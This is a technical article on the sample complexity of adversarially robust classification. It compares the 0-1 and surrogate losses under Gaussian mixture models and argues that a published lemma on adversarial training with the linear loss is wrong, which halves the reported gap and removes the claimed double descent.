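# Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Classification: The 0-1 Loss Compared with Surrogate Losses

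## Adversarial training, error rates and the losses that stand in for them

Adversarially robust classification studies classifiers whose inputs an attacker may alter slightly to cause a mistake. In the standard example, changes to a stop sign that are too small for a person to notice can lead an image classifier to label it a speed-limit sign, as Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) recount in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how training data affect robustness. The attacker changes only the input to the trained classifier. Corrupting the training data, or poisoning, is a separate subject.

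Adversarial training, the most common way to harden a classifier during training, alters each training example in the worst way the attacker could and then fits the classifier to the altered examples. Xiong and colleagues conclude from 77 papers that a classifier needs more training examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. Theorems about how many more use different measures of success. Some bound the rate of wrong labels, while others bound the average of a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise and analyse. Results about that quantity may not carry over to the rate of wrong labels.

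### A classifier and its adversary

In a two-label version of the sign problem, y = +1 means a stop sign and y = −1 means a speed-limit sign. The input x is a list of d numbers, one brightness per pixel. The classifier computes a score f(x) and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The product y·f(x), called the signed score, is positive exactly when the output is correct.

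With three pixels and weights w = (2, −1, 1), a stop sign at x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) has the score 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.3, and the classifier labels it correctly. An adversary who can move each pixel by up to 0.2 does the most damage by lowering the first and third pixels, whose weights are positive, and raising the second, whose weight is negative. The input becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and the score falls to 0.5, which is still positive, so the label is still correct. If each pixel can move by up to 0.4, the same strategy lowers the score to −0.3, and the classifier labels the stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

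The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. Under the ℓ₂ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. Much of the experimental work uses ℓ∞, and the theoretical work has largely done the same.

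Adversarial training then solves a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Given n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n), a family F of classifiers and a loss ℓ, it looks for

min over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(yᵢ·f(x′)) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses the average loss in the training objective, and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) uses the sum, but the same classifier minimises both. The training examples are uncorrupted, and the learner adds the perturbations. Training a neural network solves neither the inner maximisation over perturbations nor the outer minimisation over classifiers exactly. The experiments in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) approximate the inner maximum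 with projected gradient descent (repeated small steps that raise the loss, each followed by a return to the allowed range) and use stochastic gradient descent for the outer minimum. The theory of linear classifiers can usually assume exact solutions to both.

### What to measure at test

A classifier's clean error is the probability that it mislabels an unperturbed test point. Its robust error is the probability that it mislabels some x′ within the perturbation budget ε of the test point. The test point is itself within the budget, so robust error is never below clean error, and the two are equal when ε = 0.

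Each error rate has a surrogate counterpart, which uses a loss ℓ in place of counting wrong labels. The clean surrogate risk is the expected value of ℓ(y·f(x)) over test points. The adversarial surrogate risk is the expected value of the largest loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause at each point. For any of these quantities, the excess risk is the difference between a classifier's value and the lowest value that any classifier could achieve.

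A single model's accuracy can differ widely between clean and perturbed images, and between training and test images. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained an image network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. It correctly labelled about 87% of clean test images and 47% of perturbed ones. Its accuracy on perturbed training images was about 50 percentage points higher than on perturbed test images. These results led theorists to ask whether the training set was too small.

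### The losses

The losses that matter for two-label problems in this literature are all functions of the signed score z = y·f(x). The table gives each loss's formula and its values at a badly wrong, a barely right and a comfortably right score.

| Loss | Formula | z = −3 | z = 0.5 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | −z | 3 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
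| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 3.05 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Ramp, with ρ = 1 | min(1, max(0, 1 − z/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average 0-1 loss is the error rate. (Some authors count a score of exactly zero as half an error, which makes no difference for continuous data but does for some toy models.) The hinge, logistic and ramp losses are called margin losses. They penalise even a correct answer if its score is small, and the penalty shrinks as the score grows. The ramp loss is also capped at 1, however badly an example is misclassified. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) call it the ρ-margin loss in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*.

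The linear loss is unbounded above and below. Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles its linear loss without changing any of the labels it assigns, so if the average loss is negative, scaling up the weights always lowers it further. A minimiser exists only if w is bounded. Min and colleagues require every weight to lie between −W and W for a constant W, while other authors bound the Euclidean length of w.

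The hinge and ramp losses are at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every score, and so is the logistic loss after division by log 2. If the average ramp loss on perturbed test points is 0.1, the robust error is therefore at most 10%. The linear loss gives no such bound.

Users of a classifier care about its error rate, but the 0-1 loss is hard to minimise directly because it is flat. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Gradient descent therefore has no direction to move in, which leaves a combinatorial search over which examples to get right. The flatness also produces ties. If a classifier splits a line at a threshold and the nearest training points on either side are at 1.2 and 1.7, every threshold between them makes the same training errors, though not the same test errors. A theorem about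 training on the 0-1 loss thus needs a tie-break rule to pick one of the many classifiers with equal training loss. Min and colleagues describe the 0-1 loss as "mathematically intractable for most data models" and say it takes too much computation to optimise in practice. Much of the theory therefore concerns surrogate losses. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if driving the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum.

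### The Gaussian mixture and the cost of an ℓ∞ adversary

Most exact results in this field assume the same simple model of the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given y, the input x is normal with mean yμ, so the two classes are centred at μ and −μ. In the simplest version, the noise is independent across coordinates with the same variance σ², so x given y follows N(yμ, σ²I). *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) allows each coordinate its own variance, and *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) allows one class to be more common than the other.

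Photographs are not distributed like two Gaussians, and Xiong and colleagues list the reliance on such synthetic models among the weaknesses of the field. Schmidt and colleagues defend the model on the grounds that if even two Gaussians require many samples, any richer family of problems that can reproduce them requires at least as many. This argument supports lower bounds, but not upper bounds or claims about the shape of a curve, which might hold for two Gaussians and fail elsewhere.

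What makes linear classifiers tractable against an ℓ∞ adversary is a short identity, the general form of the three-pixel calculation above. Write the perturbed input as x + δ, with every |δⱼ| at most ε. The signed score becomes

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ + Σⱼ y wⱼ δⱼ.

The adversary controls only the last sum, and can minimise each of its terms separately. The lowest possible value of y wⱼ δⱼ is −ε|wⱼ|, which it reaches when δⱼ has size ε and the opposite sign to y wⱼ. Adding up over coordinates gives

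min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The best attack does not depend on x at all: one fixed perturbation is the worst case for every stop sign, and its negative for every speed-limit sign. For the three-pixel classifier ‖w‖₁ is 4, so a budget of 0.2 costs 0.8 of score, which takes 1.3 to 0.5.

Other norms change only the penalty. Awasthi and colleagues state the general rule that an ℓ_r adversary subtracts ε times the dual norm of w, whose exponent r* satisfies 1/r + 1/r* = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so an ℓ₂ adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₂.

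The identity also removes the inner maximum from adversarial training. Every loss in the table falls or stays level as the score rises, so the worst-case loss is the loss at the worst-case score, and training only has to minimise the average of ℓ(yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁). Because the expression in the brackets is concave in w and ℓ never increases with it, the objective is convex whenever ℓ is convex. Dobriban and colleagues give this as the reason to prefer convex surrogates such as the hinge, since every local minimum is then global and standard methods solve the problem efficiently. With the 0-1 loss, the same objective is discontinuous and non-convex.

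### Both error rates in closed form

For the Gaussian mixture the identity leads directly to exact error rates. Multiplying x by its label moves both clouds to the same place, so yx follows N(μ, σ²I) whichever label came up. The signed score y⟨w,x⟩ = ⟨w, yx⟩ is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and so normal itself, with mean ⟨w,μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. A clean error occurs when it falls to zero or below. If Φ(t) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t,

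clean error = Φ( −⟨w,μ⟩ / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

A robust error occurs when the score after the adversary's subtraction falls to zero or below, which shifts the mean and leaves the spread alone:

robust error = Φ( −(⟨w,μ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Dobriban and colleagues derive the second formula for any norm, with σ = 1 and weights of length one. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes the linear loss but neither rate.

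Suppose a classifier gives weight 1 to each of 100 features, and each feature has mean 0.2 in the positive class and noise with standard deviation 1. Then ⟨w,μ⟩ = 20, ‖w‖₂ = 10 and ‖w‖₁ = 100. The clean error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 can move each feature by only a tenth of its standard deviation, but this lowers the average score from 20 to 10 and gives a robust error of Φ(−1), or 15.9%. At ε = 0.2 the average score falls to 0 and the robust error reaches 50%. An ℓ₂ adversary with ε = 0.1 lowers the average score by only 1, for a robust error of 2.9%. Much of the harm from an ℓ∞ adversary comes from the sum of many tiny changes, which is why the number of features d appears in so many of the sample-size results.

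Schmidt and colleagues use an upper bound on robust error instead of the exact formula. For the classifier above with the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, their bound is e^(−1/2), about 61%, while the true robust error is 15.9%. The bound can show how the number of samples needed grows with d, but it is too loose to predict the error of a particular classifier.

### Three meanings of "needs more data"

Papers on adversarial training often conclude that it needs more data, or that more data does not help. Such a conclusion can mean at least three different things.

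One question is about sample complexity, which is how many training examples are enough to bring a given error below a given level. Schmidt and colleagues compare the number of examples that suffices for a clean error of 1% with the number that suffices for a robust error of 1%. Even if the number is large, the error may still fall steadily as examples are added.

Min and colleagues study the learning curve, which is the expected test loss as a function of the training set size n. They measure the adversarially trained classifier's loss on clean test points, average it over possible training sets, and ask whether the average falls as n grows. In some settings it rises. They call this average the generalization error, but Yin and colleagues use the same term for the difference between test loss and training loss, which can be small even when the test loss is very high.

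Chen and colleagues train one classifier adversarially and another in the ordinary way on the same n examples. The cross generalization gap is the clean test loss of the adversarially trained classifier minus that of the ordinary one. This gap can widen while both classifiers improve, so a widening gap alone is not evidence that more data hurts. For example, if more data lowers the ordinary classifier's loss from 0.30 to 0.10 and the adversarially trained classifier's loss from 0.35 to 0.25, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.15.

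Dobriban and colleagues plot another difference, the robust error rate of one adversarially trained classifier minus its own clean error rate. They describe their curve for the linear loss as consistent with the work of Chen and colleagues, but the results agree only loosely, because Chen and colleagues compare the linear loss of two classifiers on the same clean points.

The combinations of training loss and test loss are just as varied, and two entries in the table below need explanation. Schmidt and colleagues do no adversarial training in their Gaussian theorems. Their classifier's weight vector is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which points in the same direction as the minimiser of the unperturbed linear loss under a bound on ‖w‖₂. The ramp-loss bounds hold for every classifier in the family at once, so they apply whether or not the learner chose the classifier by minimising the ramp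 loss.

| Training loss | Test loss | Test points | Who studied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, perturbed | Linear | Clean | Chen and colleagues; Min and colleagues (theorems) |
| Linear or hinge, perturbed | 0-1 | Clean and perturbed | Dobriban and colleagues (simulation) |
| Linear, unperturbed (averaging) | 0-1 | Clean and perturbed | Schmidt and colleagues (theorems) |
| 0-1, perturbed | 0-1 | Clean | Min and colleagues (theorem for a toy model, simulation for one feature) |
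| 0-1, perturbed | 0-1 | Perturbed | Dobriban and colleagues (convergence bound for linear classifiers) |
| Ramp, perturbed | 0-1 | Perturbed | Yin and colleagues; Awasthi and colleagues (bounds) |
| General surrogate, perturbed | 0-1, as excess risk | Perturbed | Frank (bounds without a sample size) |

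## Adversarial training with the linear loss: what more data does

The most detailed theorems on how adversarially trained classifiers respond to more data come from Chen and colleagues, who study the cross generalization gap, and Min and colleagues, who study the learning curve. The two papers, which share three authors, both conclude that more data can increase the linear loss on clean test points.

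Both papers also use the same formula for the trained classifier, which is wrong whenever a feature's average in the training data is smaller than the perturbation budget. With the right classifier, the gap is exactly half what Chen and colleagues give, and it rises and falls over the same sample sizes. The correction changes the learning curves more. Min and colleagues conclude that the test loss can fall, rise and then fall again as data are added. With the right classifier, this does not happen under the conditions of their theorem, though their result for very strong adversaries still holds.

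### The theorems as published

The data come from the Gaussian mixture of the previous section, with a mean μ(j) ≥ 0 and a standard deviation σ(j) for each feature j. W again limits the size of every weight. The expected linear loss of a weight vector w on clean test points is −⟨w,μ⟩. Giving every feature the weight W minimizes this loss, at −W times the sum of the means. The zero vector has a loss of 0, and a positive loss means that the weights have the wrong sign on balance.

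Chen and colleagues describe what one might expect of the gap between adversarial and ordinary training: it should never be negative, it should shrink as data are added, and it should vanish in the limit. They prove the first of these and show that the other two can fail. When all features have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ε is below μ, the gap strictly increases with n as long as

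n < max{ 3/2, 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) } · (σ/μ)²,

and strictly decreases once

n ≥ ( K₀ + 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) ) · (σ/μ)²,

where K₀ is a universal constant whose value they do not give. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the guaranteed increase lasts while n is below 6 for ε = 0.5, below about 18 for ε = 0.9 and below about 37 for ε = 0.99. Noisier features and a budget closer to the mean both prolong it. If the features differ, the theorem uses the smallest of their thresholds for the increase and the largest for the decrease.

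If ε is larger than every mean, the gap increases at every n. As n goes to infinity, a feature contributes 2Wμ(j) to the gap if its mean is below ε, Wμ(j) if its mean equals ε, and nothing if its mean is above ε. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not always close the gap.

Min and colleagues drop the comparison with ordinary training and divide adversaries into three regimes, using two constants 0 < δ₁ < δ₂ < 1:

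| Regime | Budget | Published result for the clean test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ε below δ₁ times the smallest mean | Falls at every n |
| Medium | ε above δ₂ times the largest mean, but below the smallest mean | Falls, then rises, then falls for good |
| Strong | ε at least as large as the largest mean | Rises at every n beyond some point |

The pattern in the medium regime is called double descent. The proof for this regime assumes that μ(j)/σ(j) is the same for every feature, but Min and colleagues consider this assumption a convenience and expect double descent without it. When all features are alike, the stage in which more data increases the test loss becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ from below.

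They explain the medium regime by two opposing effects. A larger training set represents the population better, which helps the learner, but it also gives the adversary more data to corrupt. They suggest that for medium budgets, the harm outweighs the benefit over some range of training set sizes.

### The classifier that adversarial training picks

The training problem has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let u(j) be the average of yᵢxᵢ(j) over the n training examples. This is the training set's estimate of the mean μ(j). By the identity in the previous section, the worst perturbation lowers every example's signed score by ε‖w‖₁, so minimising the average worst-case linear loss means maximising

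⟨w,u⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ ( u(j)w(j) − ε|w(j)| ).

No term involves more than one weight, so we can choose each weight separately. Dropping the index, we choose the w between −W and W that maximizes uw − ε|w|.

For a positive weight the expression equals (u − ε)w. If u is greater than ε, it grows with w and the best choice is W. If u is less than ε, every positive weight makes the expression negative. For a negative weight the expression equals −(u + ε)|w|, which is positive only if u is below −ε, and then the best choice is −W. When u lies strictly between −ε and ε, every nonzero weight scores below zero, so w = 0 is the best choice. The solution is therefore

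w = W·sign(u) if |u| > ε, and w = 0 if |u| < ε.

(If |u| equals ε exactly, several weights tie, but with Gaussian data this has probability zero.)

Adversarial training with this loss gives full weight to every feature whose training average exceeds the budget ε in absolute value, and gives the rest zero weight. Ordinary training is the case ε = 0, so it gives every feature the weight W·sign(u), however small its average.

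A lemma in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) shows that weak features can be discarded in the same way for a different Gaussian mixture. Minimising the adversarial risk there can give all features but one a weight of zero, again because setting those weights to zero can only lower the risk.

### Where the published formula goes wrong

The lemma in Chen and colleagues' appendix, which Min and colleagues restate and use, gives a different answer:

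w = W·sign(u − ε·sign(u)).

For |u| > ε, the formula agrees with the solution above. For |u| < ε, subtracting ε·sign(u) from u changes its sign, so the formula gives the feature its full weight with the wrong sign. The resulting score is −W(|u| + ε), which is lower than the score of 0 at w = 0.

Suppose u = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and W = 1. The published formula gives w = −1, which scores −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4. A weight of +1 scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and a weight of 0 scores 0. The formula gives the worst weight in the allowed range whenever |u| is below ε, as it is here.

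The proof mishandles the absolute value. It first requires w to have the same sign as u, which is harmless because a nonzero weight of the opposite sign is never the best choice. Then |w| equals w·sign(u), and the objective becomes w·(u − ε·sign(u)). But the proof maximises this expression over all weights from −W to W, including those of the opposite sign, for which the substitution turns the penalty into a reward. In the example, the altered objective is −0.4w, which reaches its maximum of 0.4 at w = −1, where the true score is −1.4. Restricting the maximisation to weights between 0 and 1, as the first step requires, gives w = 0.

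The formula does solve a different problem, in which the adversary commits to an attack on a classifier whose weight has the same sign as u, and the learner then chooses the best weight against that fixed attack. The attack moves the feature's average from u to u − ε·sign(u), and the published lemma gives the learner's best reply. But when |u| is below ε, the adversary can then reverse the attack, the learner reverses the weight in response, and the cycle repeats. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) proves that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone), which is robust. In adversarial training as both papers define it, the adversary responds to whatever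 weight the learner chooses, so the formula for a fixed attack does not apply.

There appears to be no published correction. The proceedings pages for the papers by Chen and colleagues and by Min and colleagues list no erratum, and the version Min and colleagues published in 2021 still contains the double descent theorem.

### The gap is half as large

The correction halves the gap between adversarial and ordinary training, because the corrected weight is always halfway between the ordinary weight and the published adversarial one. When |u| > ε, all three weights are the same. When |u| < ε, ordinary training gives W·sign(u), the corrected solution gives 0, and the published formula gives −W·sign(u).

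The linear loss is proportional to the weight, so the corrected test loss is also halfway between the other two, and the corrected gap is exactly half the published one. This holds for every training set and every data distribution, not only on average. Halving the gap does not change its sign or where it rises and falls, so the thresholds in n that Chen and colleagues prove still hold, as does their result that the gap is never negative. Only the limits change. With unlimited data, a feature contributes Wμ(j) to the gap if its mean is below the budget and Wμ(j)/2 if the two are equal.

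For exact values, note that u is normal with mean μ and variance σ²/n. Per feature, the expected clean loss is

ordinary training: −Wμ[ 2Φ(μ√n/σ) − 1 ],

adversarial training: −Wμ[ Φ((μ − ε)√n/σ) + Φ((μ + ε)√n/σ) − 1 ].

The expression for adversarial training is −μ times the expected weight, which is W[P(u > ε) − P(u < −ε)]. The table gives the values for one feature with μ = 1, σ = 2, ε = 0.9 and W = 1.

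| n | Ordinary training | Adversarial, published formula | Adversarial, corrected | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.383 | −0.315 | −0.349 | 0.034 |
| 4 | −0.683 | −0.340 | −0.511 | 0.172 |
| 16 | −0.954 | −0.204 | −0.579 | 0.375 |
| 100 | −1.000 | −0.383 | −0.691 | 0.309 |

From n = 1 to n = 16 the corrected gap grows more than tenfold because ordinary training improves faster than adversarial training, though both improve throughout. Ordinary training needs only enough data to get the sign of u right, while adversarial training needs enough to put u above 0.9 when the true mean is 1.

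The gap can also be written as

Wμ · [ P(0 < u < ε) − P(−ε < u < 0) ].

The first probability is the chance that adversarial training discards a feature that ordinary training would have used correctly. The second is the chance that it discards one that ordinary training would have used with the wrong sign, which is a benefit. With one training example, u has a standard deviation of 2, so it is almost as likely to fall just below zero as just above it (14% and 17%), and the two effects nearly cancel. With 16 examples, the standard deviation is 0.5, and discarding the feature hurts 40% of the time and helps only 2% of the time. The gap is largest at about n = 24, slightly past the range where the theorem guarantees that it increases, which ends at about n = 18. As n grows further, u settles near 1, above the budget, and the gap closes.

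If the mean is below the budget, u settles inside the range where adversarial training discards the feature. With each added example, training becomes more likely to discard it, and the gap widens towards Wμ.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for data in which each feature takes only two values. In their Bernoulli model, feature j equals yθ(j) with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθ(j) otherwise, where θ(j) is the size of the feature and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how reliably the feature agrees with the label. The average of y·x(j) is τθ(j), which takes the place of μ(j). The gap in this model oscillates as n grows, so they prove that it stays within a strip around a second curve and describe how that curve rises or falls.

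The filter explains the oscillation. Their plot uses θ = 1 and ε = 0.2. With eight examples, the feature's average is a multiple of 1/4, because each value is +1 or −1, so it is either zero or larger than 0.2 in size. Adversarial and ordinary training then pick the same classifier (if a feature with an average of exactly zero gets no weight), and the gap is zero. With seven examples, the average can be 1/7 or −1/7. Adversarial training discards the feature in those cases, so the gap is positive. The correction halves this gap too, because the midpoint argument does not depend on the distribution.

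### The learning curve loses its double descent

The learning curve changes more, because it is no longer a difference between two classifiers. For one feature with ε at most μ, (μ − ε)√n/σ never falls and (μ + ε)√n/σ always rises as n grows, so the sum of the two Φ terms rises and the loss falls at every n, for any σ. If ε is no larger than the smallest mean, the loss falls for every feature, and so does the total. This case covers the whole medium regime of Min and colleagues, so none of it shows double descent.

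In the table, the loss under the published formula gets worse, rising from −0.340 at n = 4 to −0.204 at n = 16, and then falls to −0.383 at n = 100. At the same values of n, the corrected loss falls from −0.511 to −0.579 and then to −0.691. Over the full range of n, the loss under the published formula falls until n is between 2 and 3, rises until n is about 19, and falls from then on. For a single feature, this rise appears once ε exceeds about 0.70μ.

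The rise comes from the ordinary classifier. The corrected weight is halfway between the ordinary weight and the published formula's weight, so the loss under the published formula equals twice the corrected loss minus the ordinary loss. Between n = 4 and n = 16, twice the corrected loss falls by 0.136 and the ordinary loss falls by 0.272, so the loss under the published formula rises by 0.136. The rise is temporary because ordinary training improves quickly with early data and then has no room left to improve.

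Min and colleagues also plot double descent for one feature with μ = 1 and σ = 2. An exact solution of the training problem could not produce that curve, so they presumably computed the plot from the lemma's classifier. Their explanation does not fit the model either, because the adversary lowers the average training score by ε‖w‖₁ however many examples there are, and so gains nothing from having more points to corrupt. More data only makes u a better estimate of μ.

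Adversarial training still learns more slowly than ordinary training, although every additional example helps. In the example with ε = 0.9, ordinary training brings the loss to −0.95 with 16 examples, while adversarial training needs about 1,080. It needs more because the relevant signal shrinks from the mean, 1, to the amount by which the mean exceeds ε, 0.1.

### When the budget exceeds the signal

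For ε greater than μ, more data eventually does raise the clean loss. Setting the derivative of the corrected loss to zero gives the turning point

n* = ( σ² / (2εμ) ) · ln( (ε + μ)/(ε − μ) ).

The loss falls until n reaches n* and then rises towards 0, the loss of a classifier that ignores the feature. With μ = 1, σ = 2, ε = 1.2 and W = 1, the loss is −0.325 at n = 1, falls to its minimum of −0.407 at n = 4, and then rises to −0.345 at n = 16 and −0.159 at n = 100.

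With very few examples, u is noisy and sometimes exceeds the budget by chance. This happens more often with the correct sign than the wrong one, so the classifier sometimes gives a useful weight to a feature that adversarial training would discard given the true mean. With more data, such cases become rarer and the weight goes to zero. The clean loss rises because the classifier is converging to the solution of the robust problem, which gives no weight to a feature whose true mean is smaller than the budget.

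The published formula gives a much worse outcome. Its loss is +0.683 at n = 100. With unlimited data the loss is +1, because the formula always gives the feature its full weight with the wrong sign. A learner who knew the distribution exactly and trained against an adversary with ε = 1.2 would not choose that weight, because its expected worst-case loss is 2.2, whereas a weight of zero has a loss of 0.

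The boundary between the regimes also moves slightly. Min and colleagues put ε = μ in the strong regime, but in the corrected model the loss at ε = μ always falls as n increases, towards −Wμ/2. As ε approaches μ from above, n* grows without limit, so the initial stage of falling loss lasts longer, and at ε = μ it never ends.

With several features, the total loss eventually rises if ε is greater than every mean. Min and colleagues write that they included the strong regime mainly for completeness, since perturbations in practice do not usually exceed the signal. Their theorem about harmful data therefore still holds, but only in a regime they consider unusual.

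That assessment may be too modest, because their three regimes leave out a budget that exceeds the means of some features and not others. Adversarial training then discards the weak features and keeps the strong ones, and the total loss can behave in more complicated ways. Suppose ten features have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2, one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 40, and ε = W = 1. The corrected loss is:

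| n | Ten weak features | One strong, noisy feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −0.08 | −0.95 |
| 4 | −1.21 | −0.16 | −1.37 |
| 64 | −0.11 | −0.61 | −0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | −1.99 | −1.99 |

The total falls, rises and falls again, so double descent is possible with the linear loss. It happens here because the classifier stops using the ten weak features before it has enough data to use the strong one well. This requires features both above and below the budget, a case the published theorem does not cover. Real data may well have such a mix, but it is an open question how often the features would have the right means and noise levels.

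### Simulations with the hinge and squared losses

Min and colleagues also ran simulations that do not depend on the faulty lemma. In one, they used a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of w. The data had two features, each with mean 1 in the positive class and standard deviation 1. They trained the classifier on perturbed points by gradient descent, then measured its average hinge loss, without the penalty, on clean test points.

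As the training set grew, this test loss fell for small budgets and rose for large ones, with the change coming between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7. Each feature's mean was 1. With the linear loss and two such features, the corrected curve would instead fall at every n for any budget up to 1. Min and colleagues suggest that in more complicated models even fairly weak adversaries may make additional data harmful. The simulation supports this for the hinge loss on one simple distribution. It does not show whether the error rate also rises, because a classifier's hinge loss can change while its predicted labels stay the same.

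A second set of simulations covers regression, where the task is to predict a number. The data follow y = w*x + e, with one input x and standard normal noise e, and the learner estimates the slope w* by minimising the squared error on perturbed inputs. The reported test loss is (w − w*)², the squared error of the estimated slope. This loss again fell with more data for small budgets and rose for large ones. The threshold lay between 0.6 and 0.8 when x was standard normal, and between 4 and 7 when x was one plus a Poisson variable with mean 5.

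Min and colleagues infer from the higher threshold that the Poisson data are more robust. They suggest this may be because Poisson inputs are whole numbers, so distinct values are always at least 1 apart, while normal inputs get closer together as the sample grows. A difference in scale is a simpler explanation for most of the gap between the thresholds. The root mean square of a standard normal input is 1, and that of the shifted Poisson input is √41, or about 6.4. Divided by this root mean square, the Poisson threshold lies between 0.62 and 1.09, which overlaps the range for normal data.

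The regression problem has a filter much like the one for the linear loss. Moving x by up to ε can raise the prediction error from |y − wx| to |y − wx| + ε|w|. With a single training point, moving w from zero towards y/x lowers the first term at the rate |x| and raises the second at the rate ε, so the learner fits the point exactly if |x| > ε and otherwise sets w to zero. With more points the solution is more complicated, but the penalty on large slopes does not fade as data accumulate. More data can then bring the estimate closer to a slope that is too small. In experiments with one-dimensional regression, Chen and colleagues also found that the gap between adversarial and ordinary training has two regimes.

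Min and colleagues' theorem for the 0-1 loss with a step-function boundary and their simulation with a single threshold do not depend on the lemma either. They also cite earlier experiments on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST as cases where clean error changes non-monotonically with sample size at realistic budgets. So there is evidence beyond the linear loss that more data can hurt an adversarially trained model on clean points. There is much less evidence for double descent at budgets below the signal, since the linear-loss proof fails and the hinge and regression simulations show only curves that fall or rise.

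## Where the linear loss and accuracy disagree about the same classifier

Chen and colleagues and Min and colleagues prove their theorems for the linear loss on clean test points, not the error rate. With one feature, the results also hold exactly for the error rate. With several features, adversarial training can give a higher linear loss but a lower error rate than ordinary training, and more data can lower the loss while raising the error rate.

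In the Gaussian mixture with noise σ in every feature, a fixed weight vector w has an expected linear loss of −⟨w,μ⟩ and a clean accuracy of Φ(⟨w,μ⟩/(σ‖w‖₂)). The loss depends only on the average signed score, ⟨w,μ⟩, while accuracy depends on that average divided by the standard deviation of the scores, σ‖w‖₂. Loss and accuracy can still disagree when w is bounded, because two weight vectors within the same bound can have different lengths.

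### One feature

With one feature, the trained weight is W, 0 or −W. The clean error is Φ(−μ/σ) for the first and Φ(μ/σ) for the last. A zero weight gives every point a score of zero. If each tie counts as half an error, which is also the error rate of a constant guess when the classes are balanced, the average over training sets is

clean error = ½ + ( Φ(μ/σ) − ½ ) · L/(Wμ),

where L is the expected linear loss. The error rate is a straight-line function of the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

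For one feature and a budget above the mean, more data produces more mistakes. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.2, the corrected loss from the previous section rises from −0.407 at n = 4 to −0.159 at n = 100 (for W = 1), and the clean error rises from 42.2% to 47.0%.

### Many features of equal quality

Now suppose that there are d features, all with mean μ > 0 and noise σ. Adversarial training gives k₊ of them the weight W, k₋ of them the weight −W, and the rest zero. Then

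linear loss = −Wμ(k₊ − k₋),

clean accuracy = Φ( (μ/σ) · (k₊ − k₋)/√(k₊ + k₋) ).

With 100 features and μ/σ = 0.2, a classifier that uses every feature with the right sign is 97.7% accurate. One that keeps only 25 of them has a linear loss a quarter of the magnitude but is still 84.1% accurate. A third classifier, with 62 right signs and 37 wrong ones, has the same linear loss as the second but is only 69.2% accurate. It is less accurate because right and wrong signs cancel in the average score but still add noise, while dropped features add none.

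Correcting the published formula therefore shrinks the gap between adversarial and ordinary training by different proportions in linear loss and in accuracy. Suppose all 100 training averages are positive but only 25 exceed the budget. Ordinary training uses every feature correctly, the exact solution keeps only those 25, and the published formula also reverses the other 75. In units of Wμ, the linear loss is −100 for ordinary training, −25 for the exact solution and +50 for the published formula, so the correction halves the gap. The accuracies, in the same order, are 97.7%, 84.1% and 15.9%, so the correction shrinks the gap from 82 percentage points to 14.

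Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in linear loss is never negative, but the gap in error rate can be. Suppose the 100 features have μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, and there are nine training examples and ε = 0.18. On average, ordinary training gives about 73 features the right sign and 27 the wrong one. Adversarial training drops about 20 of the former and 15 of the latter, leaving 52 with the right sign and 13 with the wrong one. The linear loss worsens from −45 to −40 in units of Wμ, but accuracy improves from about 81% to 83%, because dropping those features removes more than a third of the classifier's noise variance and only an eighth of its average score.

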